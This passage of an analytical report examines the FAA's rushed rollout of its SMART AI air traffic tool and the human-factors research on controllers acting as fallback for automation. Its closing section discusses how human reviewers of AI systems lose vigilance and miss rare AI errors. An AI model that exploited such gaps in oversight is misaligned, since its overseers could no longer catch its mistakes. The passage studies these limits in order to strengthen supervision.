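On the day SMART launched, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National Airport, called on the FAA to suspend it. Belmore (2026), in *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*, reports that Beyer had been told controllers were not consulted on its design or trained on it beforehand. By 2 October, a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries, according to Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*.

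In the 9 October letter, other lawmakers asked what consultations the FAA had held with the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, and what training staff had received. They also asked how SMART had performed in tests with severe weather, degraded data or system outages. Four days later, 23 House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to review the tool, as Johnsson (2026) reports in *Democratic lawmakers take aim at FAA’s new AI-driven air traffic tool*. They wrote to the office that front-line safety staff "apparently had little to no input" into the tool's development, as quoted by Ortutay and Funk (2026) in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*.

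The lawmakers understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national deployment. Counted from the launch, that period would have ended on 20 December, but the FAA expanded SMART after 50 days. The agency may have had good reasons, such as early results or the tool's limited role, but the shorter trial made it less likely that staff encountered a rare failure before the expansion.

On 24 November, two weeks after the expansion, 24 House Democrats wrote that they had still received no substantive proof that the FAA had properly validated SMART. They asked what would keep air traffic control running during a SMART outage, and raised reports of possible retaliation against employees who had questioned the pace of the rollout (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*). The FAA declined to comment and said it would reply to the lawmakers directly, according to a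 Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*.

The agency's strongest answer is that SMART does not feed information directly into the control system. It ruled SMART out as a cause of that month's nationwide ground stop for the same reason. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called SMART essentially "dumb AI". The agency's answer is a good reply to the fear that software will misdirect an aircraft, but it doesn't address the questions about training or what planners would do after months of relying on SMART.

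### Responsibility without a time limit

The controllers' federation, IFATCA, objects to the assumption behind most fallback plans, that people can move from controlling to monitoring and still step in when needed. *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024), its guidance on designing new technology, argues that attempts to remove human operators may make them more important, because automation lacks their adaptability. The guidance adopts a principle from the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that more advanced control systems make the operator's contribution more crucial. It also cites a 1951 report by Paul Fitts, who wanted human roles in air traffic control to be "active rather than passive ones".

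The experiments support part of this position. Controllers who only monitored traffic found conflicts later when it was heavy, and they remembered less. But the controllers NASA tested resolved conflicts reasonably quickly after looking at a blank screen, as long as software pointed out the aircraft. Being active seems to matter most when the software has missed something, and less when it gives a clear, early warning.

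IFATCA also rejects the usual division between human and technical failure. Because people build the technology as well as use it, IFATCA regards every failure as human and sees the task as "apportioning responsibility between humans". On that view, when a controller receives an impossible conflict 20 seconds before loss of separation, the designers who chose the warning time and the managers who chose the traffic level share responsibility with the controller for the result.

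The federation uses the definition of AI that EASA, the European regulator, published in 2020. It covers technology that enhances human performance, but also technology "replacing people on execution of non-routine tasks". This is hard to reconcile with human fallback, because recovering from a failure is about the least routine task a controller has. If AI takes over both ordinary and unusual cases, controllers won't get practice at either.

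None of these principles sets a time limit. A designer could keep controllers active and share responsibility fairly without knowing whether the controllers had ten seconds or three minutes to respond. The other requirements that apply to these projects are similar. The objectives for Bluebird's agents, which derive from British training rules and international guidance, include issuing instructions "in a timely manner" but don't specify a number of seconds. In the United States, a White House budget office memorandum covers high-impact AI, including AI in traffic control systems. The practices the lawmakers cite from it are testing before deployment, an impact assessment with independent review, and enough operator training.

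Regulators have good reason not to set one recovery time for every system, because a safe time depends on the traffic, the warning and whether one aircraft or two can turn. But they could require each developer to state how much time controllers would have in a given failure and show that nearly all controllers can act within it.

To be 95% confident that at least 95% of controllers would respond in time, a developer would need to test 59 controllers on the failure and have all 59 succeed. If one responded too late, the test would need more people. Each controller could count only once, so most of the experiments on professionals were too small to meet this standard even with perfect results.

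### Other AI systems under human supervision

Some writers apply this research beyond air traffic control. Pak has asked whether the lumberjack effect extends to ordinary users of generative AI. Carvell and colleagues compare their examination with tests of language models on medical licensing and bar exams, and with the staged scenarios that engineers use to assess self-driving cars. These comparisons mostly concern how to test the AI. Passing a professional examination is evidence of an AI's competence, but it doesn't test whether the person supervising the AI would notice a mistake.

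The effect of rare failures is likely to carry over, because it depends more on human attention than on aircraft. If an AI system makes one serious error in every 10,000 actions and a person reviews 200 actions a day, the reviewer will see an error about once every 50 working days. The correct actions in between give the reviewer reason to check less carefully. An experiment with several errors an hour would therefore overestimate how alert the reviewer would be at work.

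An AI system that doesn't detect its own mistake can't warn anyone about it, just as a conflict probe can't highlight a conflict it has missed. Lost practice should also be a problem wherever people stop doing the work they are supposed to check, though how fast they lose the skill probably varies by task. There is too little evidence on controllers to estimate the rate for anyone else.

Air traffic control is also a favourable case for human fallback because controllers train for months, pass examinations and must practise regularly to keep their licences. Many people who supervise AI systems have no comparable training, so results from certified controllers may overstate how well those people would do.

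Control centres can also reduce traffic when something fails. Many AI systems have no equivalent, because the harm comes from a single action rather than a series that someone could limit. But some are easier to stop than air traffic. A person can pause a program that is writing software and spend an hour studying what it has done, whereas aircraft keep moving while the controller thinks. Pausing is less useful once the program has sent a message or made a payment.

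The biggest difference may be in recognising an error. In air traffic control, a radar recording can show afterwards whether two aircraft kept the required separation. But that measure alone would have missed the unsafe instructions that the Bluebird assessors found in exercises without a single loss of separation. Where there is neither a minimum distance nor an experienced examiner, a supervisor may never learn that the AI was wrong, so there would be no recovery to time.
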